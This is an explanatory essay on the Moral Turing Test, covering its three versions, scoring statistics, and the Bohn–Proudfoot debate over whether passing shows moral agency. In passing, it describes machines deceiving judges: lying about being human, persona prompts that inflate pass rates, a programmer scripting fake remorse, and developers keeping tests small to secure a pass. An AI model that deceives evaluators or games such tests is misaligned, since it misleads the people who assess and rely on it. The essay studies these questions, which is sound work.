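# The Moral Turing Test and the Problem of Moral Disagreement

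## The Moral Turing Test, its versions and the disagreement it was meant to avoid

In the Moral Turing Test, human judges assess a machine's morality by comparing its moral answers or actions with a human's. Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the test in 2000 in "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", which contains three versions of it. They modelled it on the imitation game, which the mathematician Alan Turing devised in 1950 to assess machine intelligence.

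Someone who wants to build a moral machine has to say what counts as moral, or there is no way to tell whether the machine works. Ethicists have argued about that for more than two thousand years and still disagree. With the Moral Turing Test, Allen, Varner and Zinser suggested avoiding this disagreement by having people judge the machine's conduct alongside a human's, without settling on a theory of morality. Much of the later debate is about whether this is possible, or whether choosing the judges, what they see and what they have to decide raises the same disagreement again.

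### The builder's problem

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) described the difficulty from an engineer's point of view. A designer can judge a chess computer by whether it wins games and a robotic vacuum cleaner by whether it cleans the floor without much supervision, but nobody has a comparable specification for moral behaviour. The designer of a household robot would have to decide whether it should rush to help a stranger if its owner's chores then have to wait, and whether it should hand control back to a human whenever every option it can find might hurt someone. An engineer might try to treat ethics as a set of constraints on the program, but would still have to make moral choices about whether to use narrow constraints ("Obey posted speed limits") or sweeping ones ("Never cause harm to a human being"), and which of them the machine may bend.

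Allen and colleagues opened with the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a branch line, where it will kill one. In a variant, the only way to save the five is to push a bystander off a bridge onto the tracks. People react differently to the two cases, although the number of dead is the same. Driverless trains were already running in Copenhagen, Paris and London, and Allen and colleagues thought that a computer might one day have to handle a similar situation.

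Part of the disagreement over such cases is between normative theories, which are general accounts of what makes acts right or wrong. Consequentialists hold that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. The best known are utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who count only consequences for welfare. Deontologists, of whom Immanuel Kant is the standard example, hold that some duties and prohibitions bind people even when breaking them would lead to better results. Virtue ethicists, who draw on Aristotle, start from character and ask what an honest, brave or kind person would do. *Consequences, norms, and inaction* (Baron and Goodwin, 2020) describes the dilemmas that psychologists usually study as ones where the utilitarian option is to act and cause some harm to prevent a greater one, while the deontological option is to hold back. In the bridge case,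 which fits that pattern, a utilitarian will tend to favour pushing, a deontologist will tend to forbid it, and a virtue ethicist could probably favour either option.

Wallach (2007), in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, said the obvious question is whose answer the builder should put into the machine. He noted that in theory one could build anything from a robot that follows a particular religion's creed to a Kantian one. The choice may be manageable within a narrow field, since medical ethics has its own widely used list of duties and cost-benefit reasoning suits finance. A machine that works across several fields has to balance several frameworks, and Wallach doubted that any single theory would make its behaviour acceptable to everyone.

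The examiner, like the builder, has to choose between conflicting moral theories. A utilitarian examiner will fail a machine that refuses to push the bystander, and a Kantian examiner will fail one that pushes. They cannot agree on which machine has passed unless they first agree on how to mark the answers.

In an interview, *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), Allen recalled being a philosopher of science and mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition, had done a good deal of coursework in artificial intelligence, and brought in Varner because Varner was an ethicist. Allen first asked whether theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed at all, and the prospects did not look good. Allen and colleagues later wrote that philosophers' principles often lead to incompatible recommendations, or to none, and that some seem impossible to compute effectively because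 the consequences of an action are essentially endless. A test of behaviour has a further appeal for someone with those doubts because it applies equally well to a machine that runs on an explicit theory and to one that learned its conduct from examples.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing had faced a similar problem. Stahl, in *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), recounts that Turing considered the question whether machines can think "too meaningless to deserve discussion", because people define thinking in such different ways. Turing replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges written messages with two hidden witnesses, a human and a machine, and each tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. If the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the human, the machine passes.

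For decades no machine passed the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Interrogators chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. The researchers instructed GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Interrogators judged it to be the human in 73% of its games, far more often than they chose the real person. Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56% with the same persona. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 got 36% and Llama 3.1 got 38%, while ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, got 23%.

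The moral versions mostly copy the three-party arrangement. In the simpler two-party game, the judge talks to one witness and has to compare it with their own idea of how humans behave. With two witnesses, the judge can compare them directly and knows that exactly one is a machine. Older language models did much worse in the three-party game than in the two-party game. Jones and Bergen cite earlier three-party experiments in which judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

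Other details of their experiment suggest a difficulty with testing morality this way. The interrogators most often based their verdicts on linguistic style, including such things as a typo, which made up 27% of the reasons they gave. They cited knowledge and reasoning much less often. A judge who is trying to spot the machine will use any difference available, even one unrelated to the quality being tested, so a machine could be identified by its punctuation in a conversation about promises and lies.

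In 19% of the games, interrogators asked whether the witness was human. Antipov (2025), in *The Moral Turing Test within the Frameworks for Normalizing Attitudes towards AI*, points out that this question has no moral content, but the answer is either honest or a lie. A machine that never lies would lose the game by answering, at least if the judge believed it. This is awkward for a test of morality. A rule against the question would fix the problem only in part, since a judge who asks about a witness's childhood, or what it most regrets, puts an honest machine in much the same position.

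### The three versions

Allen, Varner and Zinser applied Turing's approach to ethics. Stahl explains the reasoning as follows. Philosophers are unlikely to agree on what constitutes morality, so there is little hope of answering directly whether computers can act morally. But researchers can test whether an independent observer takes a computer for a moral being, and could use that as the criterion.

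In the imitation version, the judge converses with a human and a machine, as in Turing's game, but only about morality. The judge might ask whether it is ever right to break a promise and press each of them about exceptions before saying which is the machine. The machine passes if judges cannot identify it "at above chance accuracy". Allen, Varner and Zinser concluded that a machine that passes "is, on this criterion, a moral agent".

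*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) makes a more modest claim for the test. It treats moral behaviour as a subset of behaviour in general, which makes the moral test a special case of Turing's. Passing it then suggests a degree of moral agency, just as passing Turing's test suggests a degree of intelligence. The paper adds that Turing's test has never been generally accepted as a reliable test of intelligence. The modest claim seems the better one, since a test that borrows Turing's logic can hardly be more reliable than the original.

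Allen, Varner and Zinser themselves saw the imitation version's heavy reliance on talk as a limitation. According to Antipov, they recognised that a test of moral reasoning might satisfy a deontologist but not others, an early form of the charge that the test's design favours particular theories. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, imagine an author who can type that it is morally good for one person to help another but who never helps anyone. The Cosmos Institute, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), distinguishes knowing which action the reasons support from being disposed to take it, and notes that people can have either without the other. A conversational test therefore overrates hypocrites and underrates people who act decently but reason poorly about right and wrong or struggle to express themselves.

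So they described an action version, in which the judge no longer talks to anyone but reads pairs of descriptions of "actual, morally-significant actions", one by a human and one by a machine, with all references that would identify the agents removed. Suppose a clerk and an automated billing system have each dealt with a customer who paid twice. In one description, the agent might notice the error and refund the money the same day, while in the other, the agent notices it and waits for a complaint. The judge then says which agent is the machine. The machine fails if judges identify it more often than they would by chance.

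Thomas and Hussain object that the action version does not escape the original problem. The judge still sees only words, and a description cannot guarantee that anyone acts well in a real situation. They even say that both versions test conversational ability. That seems too strong for the action version, because the descriptions must be of things the agents actually did, and the machine does not have to say anything.

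Editing the descriptions is difficult, though. The editor has to decide which details reveal whether the agent is a human or a machine and which bear on the morality of the act, and sometimes one detail does both. A robot that goes into a burning house to fetch a child risks damage to its hardware, while a firefighter who does the same risks death. The judge needs to know about that risk to see why the firefighter's act was brave, but mentioning it reveals which agent is human.

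Allen, Varner and Zinser moved on from the action version for a different reason, which was that a machine could give itself away by being better than people. Suppose judges compare pairs of actions, one by a human and one by a machine, and the machine returns every lost wallet while the humans keep some. The judges will soon guess which is the machine, and it will fail the test because of its honesty. They concluded that distinguishability was the wrong criterion. In 2000 this worry concerned hypothetical machines, but it has since become practical. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a Modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) found that American adults who did not know the source rated moral evaluations by the language model GPT-4 above human ones on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness.

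The comparative version keeps the pairs of descriptions but asks the judge whether one agent is less moral than the other. The machine passes if judges do not pick it as the less moral agent significantly more often than they pick the human. It can pass even if judges recognise it as the machine every time.

The comparative version still uses the human as the standard, however, and the test's inventors had doubts about that standard. Allen and colleagues recalled in 2006 that one problem raised in the original paper was that a machine indistinguishable from humans might still fall short of what people should want from it. The comparative version does not penalize a machine for being better than the human, but it does not require the machine to be better either. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015) argue in *Issues in robot ethics* that a machine that merely matches humans may be as fallible as they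 are, and that people may want machines that do better at ethics and are not distracted by irrelevant observations, if only for safety. They therefore describe the comparative version as a way to find out which agent is "unfailingly more moral" across a set of situations. This standard is far harder to meet than Allen, Varner and Zinser's original rule, under which a machine only has to avoid coming out clearly worse, and what counts as clearly worse depends on the numbers.

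### How the scoring works

A single verdict shows very little, because a judge who guesses between two agents will be right half the time. Testers have to collect many verdicts and check whether judges were right more often than guessing would plausibly explain. By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if judges who were only guessing would do at least that well less than 5% of the time.

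If judges make 100 identifications in the imitation or action version, pure guessers will get 58 or more right about 6.7% of the time, and 59 or more about 4.4% of the time. At the 5% level, the judges therefore need at least 59 correct answers to beat chance, and the machine passes if they get fewer. With only 20 identifications, guessers get 14 or more right 5.8% of the time and 15 or more 2.1% of the time, so the judges need 15. A machine that they spot 14 times in 20, or 70% of the time, still passes.

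The table below extends the calculation. Its last column gives the probability that the machine still passes, assuming judges can identify it with a long-run accuracy of 60%.

| Identifications | Correct answers needed to fail the machine | As a share | Chance that the machine passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 87% |
| 50 | 32 | 64% | 66% |
| 100 | 59 | 59% | 38% |
| 1,000 | 527 | 52.7% | practically zero |

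The same machine, with the same judges, will usually pass a small test and fail a large one, so a developer who wants a pass has a reason to keep the test small. More generally, a test that fails to detect a difference does not show that there is none.

Jones and Bergen ran into this problem in their Turing test. In the online sample, interrogators facing GPT-4.5 without its persona correctly chose the human in 44 of 76 games, or 58%. That was not significantly better than chance, although the same rate over 1,000 games would have been, by a wide margin. Among the undergraduates, interrogators correctly chose the human over the same model in 47 of 65 games, which was significant. The researchers included ELIZA as a safeguard. If interrogators had been guessing or not paying attention, they would have confused ELIZA with humans too, but they did not.

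This check is sensible, and a moral version of the test could copy it by including a machine that gives plainly terrible moral answers. But it shows only that judges can notice a large difference. Judges who can tell a 1960s chatbot from a person might still miss subtler faults, which may be the dangerous ones in ethics.

A stricter tester could reverse the burden of proof by deciding beforehand what accuracy in detecting the machine is tolerable, say 55%, and passing the machine only if the results rule out anything higher. This takes a lot of data. If judges get 50 of 100 identifications right, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 40% to about 60%. To exclude an accuracy above 55% at the one-sided 5% level, the tester would need roughly 270 identifications even if exactly half were correct. These figures all assume independent verdicts. Ten verdicts from one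 judge who has a fixed idea of how machines talk provide less evidence than ten verdicts from ten judges.

The comparative version applies the same arithmetic to the number of times judges pick the machine as the less moral agent. If they must choose in each of 100 pairs, the machine passes unless they pick it at least 59 times. If they may also answer "neither", one natural way to score is to count only the pairs in which they chose. Suppose they answer "neither" in 60 pairs, pick the machine in 25 and pick the human in 15. The machine passes even though the judges picked it more often than the human, because significance requires at least 26 of the 40 choices.

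Suppose that judges see 100 pairs and recognise the machine that hands in every wallet in 80 of them, and that in those same 80 pairs they call the human less moral. The machine fails the action version badly. It passes the comparative version easily, as Allen, Varner and Zinser wanted, because judges can call it less moral in at most 20 pairs.

But counting pairs gives every case the same weight, however serious it is. A machine might behave slightly better than the human in 90 everyday situations and do something appalling in the remaining ten. Judges would pick it as the less moral of the two only ten times, and it would pass as easily as the wallet machine. To prevent this, testers can give grave cases more weight or require that the machine not lose any single comparison by much. Either way, they have to decide how many small kindnesses make up for one atrocity, if any number does, which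 is the kind of moral decision the test's inventors hoped to avoid.

### Moral agents and morally good agents

Allen, Varner and Zinser treated a pass in the imitation version as grounds for calling a machine a moral agent. A moral agent is a being whose conduct others can assess as right or wrong. In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), Himma connects the idea with accountability, since a moral agent has duties and is answerable for its behaviour under moral standards. An embezzler is a moral agent in this sense, which is why people blame an embezzler who ruins a bank but not a flood that does the same. Calling a machine a moral agent therefore does not imply that it is morally good, which would require it to act or judge well too.

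The imitation version tests agency at most, because the judges only have to decide which answers came from a machine, not whether the answers are good. If the human witness is an embezzler who makes excuses for stealing, a machine that makes similar excuses will pass, and a more scrupulous one may fail. In the action version, too, a machine does best by being about as honest as the people it is compared with.

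The comparative version measures goodness against whichever humans the testers choose, and it takes agency for granted. A lift door reopens whenever its sensor registers a hand. Described as "The agent noticed the child's hand and stopped at once", this would compare well with a good deal of human conduct, but nobody holds a lift door accountable for anything. Allen, Varner and Zinser replaced identification with comparison to correct the pass mark, but they also changed what a pass is evidence of. A machine could pass the comparative version without being a moral agent, or fail it despite being one, as many people would.

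Gerdes and Øhrstrøm give arguments for and against the view that good conduct is enough to make a good agent. People call someone generous after seeing her act generously, and they have no other evidence, so it seems unfair to demand more of a robot. Classical utilitarians can readily accept this because they judge acts only by their consequences, but most moral philosophers cannot. Aristotle distinguished between being good and merely acting good, and Kant tied morality to a good will, the capacity to act from a sense of duty.

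Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also borrow a four-level scale from the philosopher James Moor. Machines at the lowest level have an ethical impact, such as the robotic camel jockeys in Qatar that spare young boys a dangerous job. Machines at the second level have protections that their designers built in, like a cash machine that blocks suspicious withdrawals. Explicit ethical agents, at the third level, reason ethically within a limited domain. Full ethical agents, at the top, have consciousness, intentions and free will, as adult humans do. Moor thought research should aim at explicit agents and regarded full ones as pure speculation. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm take the same practical view. They grant that inner states may well count, but hold that performance is all anyone can observe in humans or robots. On their account, a robot does not need free choice to pass the test, although it does need some representation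 of what acting freely means.

Allen and colleagues took a similarly pragmatic approach in 2006, putting off the question of whether a machine can be genuinely ethical and looking for ways to make machines act as if they were moral agents. They disagreed among themselves about whether a computer with the right program could have a mind, but thought the engineering could proceed regardless. The comparative version of the test suits that purpose better than the other two, because a builder who wants acceptable conduct has little need to establish that the machine is a moral agent. It is almost no help in deciding whether to blame the machine when things go wrong.

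Sparrow's *The Turing Triage Test* (2004) addresses another question, whether people owe a machine anything. It proposes to assess a machine's moral standing by asking whether a choice between saving the machine and saving a human patient could be a real dilemma.

### Two kinds of neutrality

Allen, Varner and Zinser offered the test as a way to "bypass disagreements about ethical standards". But philosophers disagree about ethics on two levels, and a test might be neutral on one but not the other.

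A test has normative neutrality if its verdict does not depend on which normative theory is correct. A utilitarian and a Kantian could then both accept the result without first settling their disagreement. The other level is metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, whether any are true and how anyone could know. Stahl defines cognitivists as those who assume that ethical statements have a truth value. Non-cognitivists deny this, and typically treat "lying is wrong" as expressing an attitude towards lying. A test has metaethical neutrality if its verdict means the same whichever account of moral truth is correct.

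The versions that rely on identification start with an advantage on the normative level, because the experimenter knows which agent is the machine and can mark each judge right or wrong without holding any moral opinion. The comparative version has no such fact to check judges against, and they must use some moral view to decide whose conduct was worse.

Suppose that in the bridge case the human declined to push the bystander and the machine pushed. One hundred judges read the two descriptions, and each consistently applies one moral theory. If 58 are deontologists and 42 are utilitarians, 58 judges pick the machine as less moral and it passes. If one utilitarian is replaced with a deontologist, it fails, even though the machine is the same. One response is to add a tolerance rule that judges must not fail a machine merely because they disagree with its moral view.

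Agreement among the judges would solve that problem but not the metaethical one. Suppose a panel never picks the machine as less moral. If moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks of them, as moral realists believe, the whole panel could be mistaken, so its verdict is at best evidence about whether the machine acts morally. If right conduct in a society is simply whatever its members approve of, and the panel represents them fairly, the verdict comes close to settling that question.

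## The case for letting judges decide without a moral theory

People recognise moral agents every day without agreeing on a theory of morality. Parents who interview a babysitter ask for references and watch how she behaves with the child. Few could say whether they are looking for respect for duty or for good consequences, and they rarely need to, because a Kantian and a utilitarian would usually hire the same person. Native speakers can hear that "she gave to him it" sounds wrong even if they have never studied grammar. A defender of the Moral Turing Test can say that judges have a comparable skill in morality, and that the test only requires them to use it.

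The skill seems most reliable when the question is whether someone is a moral agent at all. People can agree on who is accountable even when they disagree about what is right. Two neighbours who disagree bitterly about abortion still hold each other answerable for their views. Each demands reasons from the other and resents bad ones, which neither would do with something they didn't consider a moral agent.

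*Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) describes a method of this kind for agency in general. The researcher watches how a system behaves, as a field biologist would, instead of examining its internal architecture, and attributes agency if doing so helps to separate what the system does from what merely happens to it. Someone who watches a crow bury a nut and come back for it a week later can attribute agency to the crow without a theory of agency. Observation alone may not show whether the crow is accountable for anything.

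Turing avoided defining thinking for a related reason. According to Wheeler's *Deceptive Appearances* (2020), Turing thought that defining "machine" and "think" by their normal use would mean polling the population, which he considered absurd. His benchmark needed no definition. In the version Wheeler describes, a man first tries to pass as a woman while a woman tries to help the interrogator. A computer then takes the man's role, with a truthful human as its rival, and passes if it fools the interrogator at least as often as the man did. Antipov compares this to pointing at a thing instead of defining it. He argues that the moral version likewise identifies something that acts morally without defining moral action.

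Antipov also notes a weakness in the comparison: a well-developed argument is itself a sign of thinking, but an elaborate justification does not show that an action was moral. The action version was meant to narrow this gap.

### Bohn's sufficiency claim

Einar Duenger Bohn, a philosopher at the University of Agder in Norway, defends the test as a behavioural one. In *The Moral Turing Test*, Bohn (2024) recommends it as "a good sufficiency test" for whether an artificial intelligence can act morally. If passing is sufficient, then any machine that passes acts morally, but one that fails might act morally too.

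This restriction answers several complaints about the original test. An honest machine may fail the imitation version because it admits to being a machine, and a machine that returns every wallet may fail the action version because it behaves too well. Mróz (2025), in *Morality of Artificial Agents*, adds that Allen, Varner and Zinser worried about young children and even animals, who can make morally significant decisions but have little ability to explain them. All of these candidates may fail although they deserve to pass, which is a problem for a test meant to sort every candidate correctly but not for the claim that passing is enough.

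One machine that passes the test without acting morally would be a counterexample to the claim that passing is sufficient for acting morally. If such machines were common, the test would be useless as a sufficiency test.

Whether an embezzler who passes the test is a counterexample depends on what "acting morally" means. In everyday English it means behaving well, which makes the embezzler an obvious counterexample. Antipov, citing Bohn, reads it as the capacity to be a moral agent, with enough autonomy to choose an action that people can describe as moral. Embezzlers are moral agents, so on that reading the embezzler is not a counterexample.

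### How a pass could be enough

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* describes three main philosophical accounts of how success in Turing's game relates to thinking. Behaviourists hold that thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks. On the inductive view, success is evidence that a machine can imitate, or perhaps duplicate, the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. On the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's response-dependence view, a machine thinks if people in the game react to it as a thinker. A defender of the moral test could adopt any of the three, and each has a different weakness.

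The behaviourist version is the simplest. If being a moral agent is nothing more than behaving like one, a machine that passes a long and varied enough test is a moral agent. Someone who accepts this doesn't have to choose between Kant and Mill, but they do have to accept a controversial theory of what moral agency is.

The inductive version needs no such position, because it treats a pass only as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on how often machines that are not moral agents pass. Suppose that one in a hundred candidate machines is a moral agent, that agents pass 80% of the time and that non-agents pass 10% of the time. Then a machine that passes has only a 7% chance of being an agent, because the many non-agents produce most of the passes. If non-agents pass only once in a thousand attempts, the chance rises to 89%. If the test also became so hard that only 40% of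 agents passed, the chance would still be 80%. A tester who wants a sufficiency test should therefore worry much more about passing non-agents than about failing agents.

To find out how often non-agents pass, however, the tester has to know which machines are non-agents, and the test was supposed to settle that. A doctor can check a quick blood test against a biopsy, but there is no comparable check for moral agency. The defender can start with clear cases, since nobody needs a theory to know that a lift door isn't a moral agent and that most adults are, and can reject any judge who confuses the two. But a language model trained on an enormous amount of human moral conversation writes like an adult, though it may be like the door in having no one there to hold accountable. A judge's success with the clear cases therefore gives little assurance about language models.

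### Proudfoot's reply

Proudfoot replied to Bohn in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* (2024). Antipov cites this reply for the objection that the moral test is vulnerable to false passes, in which a machine passes because its programmer was cunning or its judge was gullible. The objection targets the right kind of error, since only false passes can refute a sufficiency claim.

Both causes are easy to imagine. A programmer who knows that judges associate remorse with sincerity can have the machine confess to a small, plausible failing early in the conversation. In Jones and Bergen's Turing test, adding only a persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's score for seeming human, and the right persona could plausibly have a similar effect on how decent a machine seems.

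Proudfoot's reading of Turing gives one reason to think Turing's own test is better protected. In 1948 Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept", and according to *Turing and Free Will* he thought that whether something is intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the object's properties. In *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, Proudfoot argues that the behaviourist and inductive readings of the test conflict with what Turing said in 1948 and 1952 and don't explain how he designed the game.

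Wheeler explains response-dependence with the example of colour. Many philosophers hold that to be red is to look red to a particular kind of observer in specified conditions. In general, x has property F if and only if observers of kind O judge x to be F in conditions C. Proudfoot's version for intelligence keeps only the "if", so, like Bohn's claim, it gives only a sufficient condition. On this version, a machine is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator, in the actual world, in an imitation game on any topic, and fools the interrogator at least as often as the man who imitates a woman does.

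Proudfoot's phrase "in the actual world" excludes machines that could exist only in a thought experiment, such as one that stores a reply to every possible conversation in an impossibly large table. The two-witness format makes the game fairer, because judges who meet witnesses one at a time are so anxious not to be fooled that they regularly mistake humans for machines. Because the criterion refers to an average interrogator, a machine does not count as intelligent merely by fooling one gullible judge.

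On this reading, Turing's test leaves little room for false passes. If the average interrogator reacts to the machine as intelligent under the right conditions, it is intelligent, whatever tricks its programmer used. The moral test would be equally protected from false passes only if morality depended on judges' responses in the same way, which is hard to believe about goodness. If the organiser of a charity impresses every donor for ten years and is then found to have kept the money, people conclude that he was never generous, even while the donors were impressed.

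Moral agency is a better candidate. The swindler was a moral agent throughout, which may partly mean that others rightly resent what he did. In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, Tigard (2021) leaves open whether responsibility consists of facts that anyone could establish objectively or has more to do with how people react to an agent. If reactions matter more, judges who treat a machine as accountable in a well-run test would be doing more than gathering evidence about it.

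A defender who takes this route has to say which judges count. Requiring judges who can tell real moral agents from fakes would exclude credulous ones, but Wheeler describes a problem with this that the philosopher Crispin Wright identified: it makes it true by definition that whatever the judges accept is a moral agent. To avoid this, the tester must describe the judges without referring to that ability, for instance as adults who have had an hour's practice and have a financial incentive to be right. Such judges may be credulous on average, especially with fluent machines. Aharoni and colleagues' finding that Americans preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to human ones shows that ordinary judges will not be hard to impress, though it does not prove credulity, since the machine's answers may have been better.

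Wheeler agrees with Proudfoot that Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent, but disagrees about how. He thinks human responses fix what the word "intelligence" refers to. On accounts of this type, people's reactions can pick out a property that investigators then study in its own right, much as people identified water by its look and taste long before chemists analysed it. A different liquid that looked and tasted the same would still not be water. If moral agency worked like this, judges would be needed to start an investigation, but they could be wrong about a particular machine, and Proudfoot's cunning programmer would be a problem again.

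### Artificial morality

Bohn's *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025) replies to Proudfoot. Antipov cites it for the point that the test concerns artificial rather than natural morality. This point could weaken the complaint about cunning programmers, because someone will always have engineered any morality a machine has. A pass that a programmer designed for would then be suspicious only if the design worked in the test and nowhere else.

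But "artificial" can mean either man-made or fake. An artificial lake is a real lake, while a glass eye is only an imitation because nobody can see with it. If artificial morality is like the lake, a machine that passes the test does act morally, and Bohn's original claim still holds. If it is like the glass eye, the test avoids many objections, but only because passing it no longer shows much about morality.

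Bohn has taken the glass-eye view of machine consciousness. In the University of Agder's *skeptical about conscious machines*, an interview about an earlier book of his on the philosophy of technology, he compared artificial consciousness to a great actor who plays Hamlet without becoming him. He was not discussing the test, and the comparison need not carry over to action. An actor playing a nurse who bandages a real cut has really bandaged it. Someone could therefore consistently deny that machines have experiences while holding that they do things, including morally significant things.

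Antipov defines artificial morality as human morality reduced to machine-readable code, which programmers achieve by formalising moral rules and turning principles into operations. This definition would be awkward for anyone who hopes to do without a moral theory, because somebody has to choose which rules to formalise. A language model that learned its moral answers from examples also might not meet this definition.

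### Testing as if

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm offer a more cautious defence, without the claim about what machines are. They introduce the test under the heading "As if" and use it to ask whether a robot acts at least according to the ethical standards normally accepted in a society. In their view, a machine that passes the test is only an early step towards an artificial moral agent.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm do give moral theory a role in designing the machine, though not in judging it. They write that a designer who wants a machine to pass must at least implement a relevant ethical theory, and they suggest that Kant's ideas could be useful. They then sketch the reasoning such a machine would need, using the work of the logician Arthur Prior. The present branches into several possible futures, and the machine has to work out which of them it ought to bring about. In Prior's notation, F(1)p means that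 p will be the case tomorrow, and M means "it is possible that". Gerdes and Øhrstrøm add O, for "it is obligatory that". One principle they consider is OF(1)p → MF(1)p, which means that if p ought to happen tomorrow, then it must be possible for p to happen tomorrow. Under this principle, a care robot would have no obligation to collect a prescription tomorrow if every pharmacy will be shut.

Prior thought that a complete description of a situation and a complete set of moral rules would together determine a person's obligations. Since nobody can obtain both, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm expect designers to limit themselves to narrow domains and keep revising the rules. Antipov similarly thinks the test could be useful for devices built for particular circumstances, such as the social robot PARO.

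GPT-4 learned from text, and it impressed Aharoni and colleagues' participants without anyone first formalizing a moral theory such as Kant's. The requirement that designers implement a theory, a natural assumption in 2015 about programs that people wrote by hand, now looks doubtful. This helps the case for judging without a theory, because the builders may not need one any more than the judges do.

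Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also discuss a scene from the film *I, Robot* that favours human judges over theories. After a car accident, a detective named Spooner is trying to save a 12-year-old girl from drowning when a robot rescues him instead, having calculated that he is more likely to survive. The robot's choice is defensible on utilitarian grounds, and also on deontological grounds through the doctrine of double effect, which can permit harm as a side effect that would be wrong as a means. An examiner applying either theory would pass the robot. Spooner thinks a human would have tried to save the girl. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm partly agree with him, concluding that any formal system of ethics will have some unacceptable consequences.

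The scene shows why someone might want people to make the final judgment, since a judge may notice something that the available theories miss. But a judge may also be wrong. Spooner is mourning a child, and his objection may come from grief, or from a preference for the young that he could not defend on reflection. Without a theory, or at least some argument, the tester cannot tell whether Spooner has noticed something the robot missed.

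Even a pass in the cautious sense has limited value outside the test. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm distinguish modelling moral reasoning from making moral decisions, and warn that a system able to pass may still not make satisfactory decisions in practice.

### Conscience and accountability

Beavers (2011) objects to judging morality by behaviour at all. Engineers need something they can build, so they redefine morality as a decision procedure. Conscience, intention and the rest of a person's inner life may then be sufficient for moral agency, but they are no longer necessary, and the difference between a full moral agent and a machine that merely reasons about ethics disappears. Beavers thinks the result is a kind of ethical nihilism, because it removes the internal sanctions and accountability on which traditional ethics relies.

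An internal sanction is what a person feels when no one else will find out. A cashier who keeps an extra twenty from a confused customer may lie awake over it and return the money in the morning. A machine might return it just as promptly because of a rule about discrepancies, and a judge who reads the two descriptions would see no difference. Beavers argues that a test that treats them as equivalent leaves out much of what people mean by morality.

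Mróz summarises a related argument by Carissa Véliz, who calls a machine that follows moral rules without feeling anything a "moral zombie". Véliz thinks that understanding what is bad about causing pain requires some experience of pain, and that entities that cannot feel cannot value anything or act for moral reasons. According to Mróz, Mark Coeckelbergh argues that robots that followed rules without emotions would be dangerous in the way psychopaths are.

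These objections particularly challenge the claim that passing the test is sufficient for acting morally. If that claim is true and acting morally requires a conscience, every machine that passes must have one. A defender of the claim must either argue that machines without a conscience could not pass, which looks less plausible as language models improve, or deny that acting morally requires a conscience. Anyone who shares Bohn's scepticism about machine consciousness but thinks a machine could pass will presumably have to deny that requirement.

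The best reply, from Gerdes and Øhrstrøm, is that people also judge one another by performance, since nobody can observe a cashier's conscience. But people interpret one another's behaviour using a good deal of background knowledge. A judge who hears a cashier express guilt knows from her own experience what guilt is like, and knows that the cashier is built much as she is. Expressions of guilt are good evidence of guilt among humans because humans usually learned the words while having the feeling. A language model learned them from text, so the same inference does not establish that it feels anything, though it might.

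*Robots and AI as Legal Subjects* (2022) makes a related objection to behavioural accounts of agency in general. Its example is the theory of Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who treat an entity as a moral agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. Anyone may define moral agency this way, but the definition is narrower than the one philosophers and lawyers normally use, and its supporters have not explained why others should adopt it.

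The practical worry is that companies could use the test to avoid blame. Mróz describes the "responsibility gap", a term from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. When a machine that learns from experience causes harm, its designers may not have been able to foresee what it would do, and the machine lacks the properties that would make blaming it meaningful. A company whose product had been certified as passing a test of moral agency could blame the machine anyway. A defender can call this a misuse of the test, but it would still be tempting. The cautious "as if" reading encourages it less, because it never describes the machine as an agent.

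### Agency or goodness

If the strongest form of the defence succeeds, it shows that the machine is a moral agent but not that it is good, because the human it matched might be callous or corrupt.

Even agency may be too much to claim for a machine. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm follow the computer scientist Drew McDermott in holding that a genuine ethical decision involves a conflict between ethics and self-interest, and that the decision-maker must be free to choose self-interest. A student who is short of money and finds a wallet faces this conflict. A machine with no use for money can reason impeccably about the wallet without being tempted to keep it. On McDermott's view, the machine would pass a test of reasoning alone, but the test would not measure the resistance to temptation that makes the student's honesty an achievement.

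The defence could extend to judging goodness in cases where moral theories agree. Kantians, utilitarians and virtue ethicists all condemn torturing a child for fun and approve of returning the wallet, so a panel could check a machine for basic decency without settling which theory is right. The babysitter argument supports that kind of check, but not a verdict on whether to push the bystander off the bridge, where judges from different traditions will fail different machines unless some rule prevents it.

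For many people who use these machines, however, goodness is what matters. Rapaport (2026) argues that Turing was right to think that whether people take a language model to be intelligent matters more than what intelligence "really is", but adds that passing or failing a Turing test has no bearing on the social and moral problems of taking the model's output at face value. Knowing that a chatbot is a moral agent is little help to someone who asks it whether to report a friend's tax fraud, because moral agents, including the friend, can act wrongly.

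## The case for grading reasons within a range of acceptable answers

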